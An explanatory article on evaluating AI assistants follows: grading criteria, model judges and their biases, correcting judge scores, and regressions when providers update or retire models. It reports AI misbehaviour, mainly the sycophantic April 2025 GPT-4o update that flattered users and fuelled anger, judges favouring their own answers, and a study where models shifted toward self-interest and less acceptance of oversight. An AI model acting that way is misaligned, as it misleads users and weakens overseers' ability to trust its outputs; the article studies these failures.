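Running the code against reference tests can expose problems of the first kind but not missing documentation, so code can pass every test and still be unfit to merge. The shop can make the same comparison by taking a random sample of responses that passed its automatic checks and asking a support manager which ones should have gone to a customer. Each rejection points to a criterion that the checks lack.

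The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and holds them to a client's standard. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The newer models had better harnesses, which may explain part of the improvement. The evaluators were standing in for clients, so the figures don't show how many buyers would have paid.

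In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many published tests into a single score. A model can therefore lead on those tests without being ready to do a particular organisation's work unsupervised.

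Epoch's previous round, in October, shows what such a standard involves. The 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results manually (Epoch AI, *Kelly Hong*).

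The score was the share of an employee's criteria that the work met, and only 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues call a 65% score "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected such work from a person or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment. For instance, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

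Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and their selection makes the result look slightly worse for AI than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks once a model can do them, the remaining ones will always look too hard for models.

The all-or-nothing standard also measures only whether the model can do the job alone. A draft that meets 65% of the criteria may still save time if an employee can find and fix the faults faster than they could do the work from scratch. Hong and colleagues accept that such drafts can help, but point out that a person still has to check them and correct each mistake.

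### Pass/fail or a scale

Average scores and completion rates can differ widely on the same work. Rox, a software vendor, tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks in December 2026. Most of the leading models averaged between 85% and 91%, but the leaders fully completed only about 30% of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%*. Ten of the 49 models did not fully complete any task.

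These figures are consistent with each other. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 88% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in about 28% of attempts (0.88^10). Rox's tasks may not have had ten criteria, but any task with many requirements will show a similar gap.

Husain and Shankar recommend pass/fail verdicts over ratings from 1 to 5. Someone eventually has to decide whether to send the reply, and a rating of 3 leaves that decision open. Graders may also use the middle of a scale differently, which could be why the experts in *DRIP-R* so seldom gave the same score. An average can also hide a serious failure, because a high score for tone can offset a low score for a payment that never arrived.

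Scoring on a scale preserves information that a pass/fail verdict discards. Suppose a team's changes raise the share of criteria that the assistant meets from 40% to 80%, but no response meets all of them yet. The pass rate is zero before and after, so the team can't see the improvement. Some qualities, such as clarity, also come in degrees, so any cut-off between pass and fail will be somewhat arbitrary.

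A team can get most of both by splitting the judgment into small pass/fail criteria, then reporting the share of criteria that a response meets and the share of responses that meet every required criterion. The first figure helps engineers, and managers can use the second to decide whether to release the product. The first can mislead because some criteria are harder than others. Hong and colleagues warn that their 65% may reflect success on the easier items, so it doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the job. Anthropic also allows a hybrid, in which some criteria are compulsory and the rest contribute to a weighted score. That suits the lamp case, where sympathy matters but can't replace the $36.

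### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues argued in 2024 that people often don't know what they want before they see any responses, although everything above assumes that they do, and that they discover their criteria by grading outputs. Husain and Shankar call the resulting change "criteria drift" and give the example of a support agent that passes refund requests to a person, as the policy requires. A reviewer might realise how frustrating this is for customers only after reading several conversations, all of which would have passed under criteria fixed on the first day.

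The objection is right about how people learn, and it's a good reason not to write the final criteria before reading real responses. But if the criteria change while a team compares two versions of its assistant, the scores aren't comparable. Suppose the old version scores 82%. The team then notices that many replies don't explain the refund amount, adds a criterion for this, and tests the new version, which scores 78%. The score fell even though the new version is better, since the old version's responses score only 71% when the team regrades them by the new criteria.

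The solution is to do the learning and the comparing at different times, on different samples:

1. Read a first sample of responses and change the criteria as often as necessary.
2. Freeze the criteria. Give them a version number and a date, and write down the reason for each change since the last version.
3. Grade a fresh sample from both versions of the assistant by the same criteria, without telling the graders which version wrote which response.
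4. If somebody finds a fault in the criteria, note it but finish the comparison. Then correct the criteria and grade the stored responses from both versions again.

The team needs a fresh sample because it has fitted its criteria to the responses it has already read. Hiding which version produced each response helps because people are tempted to excuse faults in a version they have just spent a month improving. Written reasons for changing the criteria also help to show whether the team has learned something or is just lowering its standards. "Customers can't tell why they got $36" is a reason to add a criterion, but "the new model always does this" is a poor reason to remove one.

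Some criteria drift more than others. The right refund for the lamp is $36 however many replies the manager reads, but her idea of a clear explanation may well change after the first twenty. The shop can therefore fix the outcomes and the "never" conditions early, and expect to revise mostly the quality criteria.

Even a criterion for the outcome can be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer. Whether the test needs correcting depends on whose interests it is supposed to represent, since an airline might not want an agent that finds loopholes for passengers. The team should keep the result as a failure until the comparison is over, then ask whoever owns the policy to decide, and apply the decision to every version it has tested.

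Freezing the criteria leaves one part of the objection unanswered. A new version may misbehave in a way that nobody saw in the first sample, and the frozen criteria won't cover it. Somebody should therefore read a few dozen of the new version's responses without the checklist, even when the score has gone up.

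## Who or what should do the grading?

The pass rule for the cracked lamp case has several parts, and no single grader suits all of them. A short program can check whether the payment system shows exactly one refund of $36.00, but not whether a customer would understand the explanation of the amount. That takes a person or a model judge, which is a language model with instructions for grading. Anthropic recommends program checks where possible, model judges where a check needs more flexibility, and people mainly to verify the results.

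| Grader | What it can detect | Cost per response | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | Facts in a record, such as the amount refunded | Almost nothing | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Person | Anything they have the knowledge and time to check | Minutes of paid work | Gets tired, skims, or applies the rule differently from a colleague |
| Model judge | Qualities of a text, such as clarity | Around a cent or less | Makes the same kind of mistake over and over |

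At April 2026 list prices, the model judges that *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens, so reading a 3,000-token conversation cost at most 1.5 cents. Checking whether a judge grades well costs more, because it can take an expert one or two days of labelling.

### When the grader is wrong and the system is right

A program check applies only the rules its author wrote, so it can reject a valid answer the author didn't foresee. This is partly why Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%. For one answer, the grading program required 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. Some tasks also involved randomness, so no agent could have reproduced the published figure exactly.

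The benchmark's own records help to separate the causes. Its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.22% with the original harness, and its page *Claude Code* lists 77.78% for the same model in the harness of that name. The new harness therefore accounts for about 36 points of the rise, and regrading for most of the other 17. (The split might look different if somebody had corrected the grading first.)

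The person who found the faults, Nicholas Carlini, works for Anthropic. The benchmark's owners spent three days checking the result before accepting it, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. A model's maker has good reason to look for grading errors that lower the model's score, but much less reason to look for errors that raise it. A team testing its own product is in the same position, so it should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

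Graders can also fail a system for following instructions. In one of its tests, METR found tasks where the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grading program required a higher one. Models that stopped at the stated target failed, and so did worse than models that ignored it. The refund assistant could also fail unfairly if it wrote "36 dollars" and the grading program searched its reply for "$36.00" instead of checking the payment record.

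### Validating a model judge

*AI Evals* recommends building a separate judge for each kind of failure, because a judge with one narrow question is easier to correct than one that grades overall quality. The shop might start with whether a reply explains how the assistant arrived at the refund amount. With 200 labelled replies, validation goes like this:

1. An expert marks each reply as a pass or a fail, and the team keeps collecting until it has about 100 of each.
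2. The team puts 20 of the replies into the judge's instructions as examples. It uses 90 for development and locks the other 90 away. Both of these groups are half good and half bad.
3. The judge grades the development group. The team works out what share of the good replies it accepts and, separately, what share of the bad ones it rejects.
4. Somebody reads the disagreements, revises the instructions and repeats step 3. Sometimes the fault lies elsewhere, for example in a wrong label or an order record that the judge never received.
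5. When the instructions are final, the judge grades the locked group. The two rates from this step are the ones to report.

The locked group serves the same purpose as the fresh sample used with frozen criteria, since none of its replies has influenced the judge's instructions. If the rates drop sharply in step 5, the team has to return to development and lock away a new group.

The two rates need separate figures because the errors have different consequences. A judge that rejects good replies wastes the time of whoever investigates them, while one that accepts bad replies hides failures. (It's safest to describe the rates in plain words. Husain and Shankar call a failure that the judge catches a "true positive", but some statisticians use the same term for a good answer that the judge accepts.)

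Even 90 locked replies give only a rough estimate of the judge's accuracy. If the judge rejects about 70% of the 45 bad replies, the 95% confidence interval for its true rejection rate is 55% to 81%.

### Why 90% agreement can be worthless

Teams often report a single number instead, the share of responses on which the judge and the expert agree. This is misleading when most answers pass. Take 100 replies, of which the expert passes 90, and two judges:

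| | Good replies accepted | Bad replies rejected | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that passes everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Judge that reads the replies | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.59 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The second judge passes 82 replies, the 81 good ones and one bad one. By chance, both graders would pass a reply 0.90 × 0.82 = 73.8% of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.18 = 1.8% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 75.6%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) = 0.59. For the first judge, chance agreement is 90%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

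Kappa also has a weakness, as *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out. It falls when one kind of answer is rare, even if the judge is just as good. The second judge gets 90% of both kinds right. Its kappa would be 0.80 on a sample with equal numbers of good and bad replies, but 0.24 on one with only 2% bad replies.

Collot and colleagues therefore prefer the average of the two rates. In one of their cases, two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, about 8% of which contained one. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 violations, while the judge with 85% accuracy missed 20. Kappa is still useful for comparing two human experts, since neither expert's labels can be assumed correct.

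### Correcting the score

Once the shop knows the two rates, it can correct the judge's total. The assistant truly passes 68% of the shop's 200 cases. Suppose a model judge gives all the verdicts, and that it accepts 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. It will report

0.68 × 95% + 0.32 × 30% = 64.6% + 9.6% ≈ 74%

The extra 6 points come from bad answers that the judge let through. To undo the error, subtract the share of bad answers accepted and divide by the difference between the two acceptance rates:

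true pass rate = (reported rate − bad accepted) / (good accepted − bad accepted)

= (0.742 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.68

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and shows that a judge's errors can raise or lower the measured pass rate. With these rates, the judge overstates the pass rate of any assistant whose true rate is below about 86% and understates it for any assistant above that. An assistant with a true pass rate of 95% would score 92%.

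The judge's errors also make improvements look smaller. If the true pass rate rises by 10 points, the reported one rises by 10 × (0.95 − 0.30) = 6.5 points.

The correction adds uncertainty, because the shop only has estimates of the two rates. With 200 graded responses and the 90 locked replies, the margin of error around the 68% is about 13 points either way. If the expert had instead graded 90 randomly chosen responses, the margin would be about 10 points. For a single score, the shop would do better without the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses. On an easier benchmark, though, even a small model was accurate enough to be worth using.

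The judge becomes worthwhile when the shop can reuse its labels for many versions of the assistant, but reuse assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for each version, which may not hold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. The first was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but a judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind. The shared rates didn't fit because the judge was much worse at spotting the first model's wrong answers than the second's.

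The refund assistant could have this problem even without a change of model. A new version might be no more accurate but write more persuasively, so that the judge accepts 40% of its bad answers instead of 30%. The judge would then report 77%, and correcting that with the old rates would give 73%, a 5-point rise even though accuracy hadn't improved. The expert should therefore label some of each new version's responses, particularly when its style has changed. When a judge can barely tell good answers from bad, Fiedler also advises making weaker claims rather than using a different formula.

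### Order, length and a familiar style

Some of a judge's errors follow a pattern. The easiest to measure is a preference for one position when the judge compares two responses side by side. Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges each pair in both orders, so a fair judge would have picked the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Qwen also gave almost identical verdicts when it graded the same pairs again, so getting the same answer twice is no evidence that the answer is right.

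The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the grader twice, with the responses swapped, and count a win only if the same response wins both times. Grading each response on its own avoids this bias.

The evidence on length is harder to interpret. Norman and colleagues found hardly any connection between length and verdict, but they used only one set of grading instructions. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judge chose the longer response in 68.7% of the cases where it picked a winner but human raters called a tie. That is fairly good evidence of a bias, since people saw no difference in quality. Most of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. A team can test its own judge by adding two sentences of polite filler to replies that should fail and checking whether any of them now pass.

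The third bias is that judges favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

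Every model favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the judges the models' names slightly reduced the effect, so they were probably responding to features of the text. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, but that may be partly because they were better, and doctors haven't finished checking them.

Precise criteria don't always remove a model's preference for its own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with pass/fail criteria that a program could verify, such as whether code passes a given test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass failing code if it had written the code itself as it was if an unrelated model had. These mistakes were rare, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. Some may not reflect favoritism, because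 a model that misreads a problem when writing code may well misread it again when grading. Most models showed no clear bias when grading whether responses followed simple instructions such as "no commas".

Husain and Shankar say it is usually fine to use the same model to run a product and to judge it, if the judge's verdicts match expert labels. That seems right for tracking a single assistant, because the judge's measured error rates already include any bias towards its own model's answers. It's riskier when the shop is choosing between assistants built on different models, since a judge related to one of them will make different mistakes on each.

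A panel of judges from several model families helps reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges reduced it but did not eliminate it. Asking one judge several times is a poor substitute. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that repeated verdicts add little when the errors are correlated. They also found that stronger judges still have order and length biases, though smaller ones.

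### When the judge changes

Sooner or later the shop will replace its judge, and the scores will move even if the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose the new judge accepts 95% of good answers, like the old one, but only 10% of bad ones. The same 200 responses now score 68% instead of 74% because the new judge correctly rejects more of the bad answers. Anyone who looks only at the weekly chart will conclude that the assistant has got worse.

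A newer judge isn't always better, either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a pipeline that used Mistral Small to score proposals and select the top 30%. Updating the model from version 3.1 to 3.2 changed 59% of the selection. The new version also gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made it nearly useless for ranking them.

An AI judge can change without anyone deciding to change it. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that when a Gemini judge labeled 150 answers again a day after the first round, its labels shifted, although the researchers had changed nothing. A Claude judge given the same test agreed with its earlier labels 95.3% of the time. The researchers then pinned the Gemini judge to one version and re-scored the affected comparisons in a single batch on the same day.

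A planned change of judge needs much the same treatment:

1. Run the new judge on the replies that the expert has already labelled, and work out its two rates. This takes no new labels, although if the team revises the new judge's instructions, it needs a locked group that it hasn't used for the purpose.
2. Have the new judge grade the stored responses from earlier versions of the assistant.
3. Compare versions only on scores from the same judge, and record the judge's name, snapshot and instructions beside every score.

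The second step works only if the shop has kept the responses. It should save each one with the order and payment records as they stood at the time, because a customer's account may have changed a lot six months later. The shop can't count on running the old judge on new responses instead, since the provider may have withdrawn that model by then.

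## What can go wrong when the model is replaced or updated?

Replacing the model that runs the refund assistant is riskier than replacing the judge, because the assistant may then reply or pay differently, whereas a new judge changes only the scores. This can happen even if the shop keeps the same system prompt, harness and policies, and the shop may not know that the model has changed.

### Upgrades, retirements and unannounced changes

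Teams often choose to switch models because a newer one is more capable, faster or cheaper. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% less than the version it replaced, according to *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026). *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models less than two months old handle most of the AI traffic in data from Vercel.

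Sometimes the provider retires a version and its customers have to switch to another. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. Its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 will stop working on December 11, 2026, about 16 months after the snapshot's date. Notice can be shorter than the policy suggests. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down in three months. Customers also lose any versions of a retired model that they have fine-tuned on their own examples. In its *Deprecation notice* for 2026, OpenAI said it was retiring older models to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler.

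A model can also change while its name stays the same, because some names point to whichever version the provider currently prefers. In 2023, software that requested "gpt-3.5-turbo" got a version from March and later one from June, although the software's developers had changed nothing.

Asking for a dated snapshot prevents this kind of change until the provider retires the snapshot, but it gives less protection against faults in the computers and software that run the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three such faults in 2025. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and another fault put stray characters into its output, although the model version had not changed.

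Customers also have to take the provider's word that a snapshot hasn't changed, because they have no practical way to check, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. (An API is the interface other software uses to send requests to a model.) A team that needs a firmer guarantee can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers.

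### Five models and four prompts

Much of the later work on this problem builds on *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024), in which Ma, Yang and Kästner had five models each label texts as toxic or non-toxic. The models were from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family and were released between March 2022 and September 2023. One dataset contained 1,000 internet comments, 41 of them toxic. The other had 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 74 of those were toxic.

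Ma and colleagues wrote four prompts for the task: a simple instruction, the same instruction placed after the text, a detailed description of toxicity, and the simple instruction with two worked examples. They set the models to give their most likely answer each time. The table shows accuracy on the internet comments, with the models in order of release:

| Model | Simple | Placed last | Detailed | With examples |
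|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 80.3% | 58.7% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 86.2% | 81.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | 76.7% | 74.3% | 91.5% | 73.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, June 2023 | 67.1% | 74.5% | 92.8% | 77.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 68.8% | 51.8% | 73.3% | 82.0% |

Ma and colleagues compared ten pairs of older and newer models, treating each pair as a possible update. Four prompts and two datasets gave 80 combinations. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of them, and 70.2% of those falls were larger than 5 percentage points.

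The headline figure is less solid than it looks because these combinations overlap. Text-davinci-003 did unusually well on the comments, so every move from it to a later model counts as a separate fall. If we count only the moves from each model to the next one, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 combinations, which is still a poor record for a series of newer models.

The updates also changed which prompt was best. Between March and June 2023, accuracy on the comments fell by almost 10 points with the simple prompt but rose by 4 points with the prompt that included examples. A developer who asked for plain "gpt-3.5-turbo" would have got this update without choosing it. The detailed prompt was the best of the four for the first four models, but on the last model it scored 8.7 points lower than the prompt with examples. A team that compares two models using only a prompt written for the old one may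 therefore reject a new model that just needs a different prompt.

Accuracy on the comments is also a questionable measure of skill, because a program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any figure in the table. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the comments by an average of 11.8 points and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8. Ma and colleagues suspect the new training method. Both results would also fit if the new version simply called fewer texts toxic, which raises accuracy when hardly any are toxic and lowers it when 43% are. As in the prime-number dispute, the update may have changed the model's usual answer more than its ability.

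### When a better score hides new failures

An average can rise while some customers get worse service. A negative flip is a test case that the old version passed and the new version fails. The number of passes after an update is

new passes = old passes − negative flips + cases newly passed

In Ma and colleagues' study, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. This happened to at least one prediction in 29 of the 33 combinations in which accuracy rose. For example, with the detailed prompt, the move to text-davinci-003 raised the number of correct answers on the comments from 861 to 938, with about 92 new successes and 15 new failures.

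Negative flips matter more than you would expect from their number, because people and software have adapted to what the old version did well. Staff at the shop check the assistant's work on fraud cases because they know it struggles with them, but nobody checks its work on late parcels, which it has handled correctly for months.

Here is an invented result for a new model on the shop's 200 test cases:

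| Slice | Cases | Old model passes | Newly failed | Newly passed | New model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 80 | 76 | 8 | 2 | 70 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 36 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| Pattern-breaking | 60 | 24 | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 136 | 15 | 25 | 146 |

The raw score rises from 68% to 73%. But the new model does worse on typical requests, which make up 90% of the traffic, so the weighted score falls from 91% to 86%, and about 520 more customers in every 10,000 get the wrong response. The cost of failures still falls, from $23,000 to about $21,400, because the new model makes fewer expensive mistakes. Whether this is an upgrade depends on how much the shop values those 520 customers. Before deciding, it should read the eight newly failed typical cases, since they may share a cause that a line in the system prompt would fix.

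Real regressions also cluster in slices. In the GitHub data, 90% of the negative flips occurred in toxic discussions, although these were only 42.5% of the total. Attacks on somebody's code made up 21.6% of the toxic discussions but 33.3% of the flips among them. (With only 74 toxic discussions, the narrower figures are rough.)

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained small open-weight models on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, the average score across seven kinds of misbehaviour did not change, even though the models' self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly shifted. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two areas, because selecting them for their large shifts probably made the shifts look worse than they were. The study shows that an average can hide such changes, but it doesn't show how often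 this happens in ordinary updates, which don't involve training on harmful advice.

Ma and colleagues argue that a team should set off an alarm when the score for a slice falls past a threshold, because individual predictions flip too often for each flip to count as a failed test. That works for most criteria, but not for the "never" conditions, where a single violation still stops the release.

The flips also affected cases where the model answered consistently. Ma and colleagues gave each text to a model 20 times with some randomness switched on, and in 63.8% of the regressions, the model gave the same answer all 20 times. A team that re-tests only borderline cases to save money would therefore miss many regressions.

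Some flips come from ordinary variation between trials rather than from the update. Kaplan suggests first comparing two samples from the same model. If the old version newly fails six cases when the shop runs it again, 15 new failures from the new version are less alarming.

Researchers had seen this problem before chatbots. Ma and colleagues cite papers from 2019 and 2020 on image-recognition services that changed over time without clear documentation. For language models, Chishti and colleagues credit Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) with showing that an update can improve a model's average performance but make it worse on individual cases. MUSCLE, the 2024 work, also proposed an update method that keeps new versions more compatible with old ones. Customers who rent a model usually can't use such methods because they don't control its training.

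### What companies run into when they switch

Some regressions change an answer's form more than its content. Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, on 25 programming prompts, with three to five runs each. Database and login code stayed fairly stable, but output varied more on tasks that required JSON, a strict format that other programs can read. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and some models added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. Such changes can break software that expects a fixed format, much as formatting marks stopped GPT-4's programs from running in 2023.

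The study was small and manual, and it compared small models with large ones as well as old with new. Sonnet 4 wrote a function that passed every test one day, but its version the next day failed a test for safe encoding. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed something behind the scenes. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary variation could explain the failure.

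There is broader evidence from a VentureBeat survey in October 2026 of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the previous 12 months while keeping the rest of the application. Among those:

- 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond the switch itself, and 36% needed more than a month
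- 13% said it took almost no effort
- 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better
- 45% said either that performance had dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the original model.

These are people's recollections, and each company decided for itself what counted as a drop. The weeks of work aren't necessarily a sign of trouble, since careful testing also takes time. Still, with a failure rate near one half, switching models is unlikely to be as simple as changing one line of code.

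Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and that a new one may behave differently. PayPal had fine-tuned a model for a shopping agent and would have had to repeat the work for each replacement, so it decided to fine-tune less. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), developers at IBM Japan, estimate that switching models will take as much prompt writing and testing as building a new application. They did not measure this, but the survey suggests that the estimate is sometimes right.

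### The update that flattered people

Providers test their updates too, with far more resources than a shop has, but they can still miss a serious regression. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

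OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

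The new version generally did well in formal tests before release, including tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but several were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the new version.

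OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because people tend to approve of flattery. Similarly, a refund assistant that paid every claim would get high ratings.

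The testers were right in hindsight, but it's hard to judge how much weight their doubts deserved, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. A company that stopped for every such doubt might never release anything. A smaller step would have been to ask the testers which conversations had bothered them, turn those into test cases, and run both versions of the model on them.

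OpenAI said that it would let problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability block a release even when its metrics looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't properly announced the April update because it expected few people to notice.

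### The same name two months later

Outsiders can sometimes see how much a model has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model played the user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

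The researchers compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with another project's August results for the same 14 openings and model name. In August, the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, helpful behaviour was more common than harmful behaviour. GPT-4o produced about the same results both times, which makes it less likely that a difference in the testing caused the reversal.

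Kirgis and colleagues' result is a good reason not to rely on an old test of a model name like "gpt-5-chat-latest". According to OpenAI's documentation, that name points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. Because they used that name, their result is not evidence that dated snapshots change. Their conclusion that attention to safety testing is "practically for naught" if models can change so quickly therefore goes too far.

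### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A team can detect a change by running a test set every day, but this is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A team can instead examine model output it already has. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of a model's output from different times by features such as word count and the share of words with more than six letters. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical method, to check whether two samples are likely to come from the same source.

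Some services report how likely the model was to choose each of several next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use these probabilities to detect changes to the model. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the probabilities. The values vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, so they average several requests and check whether the averages have moved by more than the usual variation. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year.

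They used this method to monitor 189 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but those were observed for a combined total of only 6.9 years. That is too little to rule out a rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the 37 affected open-weight models hosted by other companies. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly.

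The method works only if the service reveals probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using inputs for which the model's most likely outputs are almost equally probable.

A model gives every possible next token a score. The setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much randomness goes into the choice between them. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by *d*, the chance of choosing the higher-scoring one is

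1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

At a temperature of 0.01, if the scores of two candidate tokens differ by 1, the model practically always chooses the higher-scoring one, and a small update that changes the difference to 1.05 has no visible effect. If the scores are tied, the model chooses each token half the time. The same small update then changes the difference to 0.05, and the model chooses one of the tokens 99.3% of the time, so answers to a repeated question almost stop varying.

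To find such inputs, the researchers send very short random texts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five inputs and later collect three more for each. Three identical answers to one evenly balanced input would happen by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen with all five only 0.1% of the time.

Daily checks on 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public record showing that Together AI, a company that hosts models, had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model with a similar name. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. The researchers chose cheap endpoints, so the number of changes is weak evidence of how often the leading models change.

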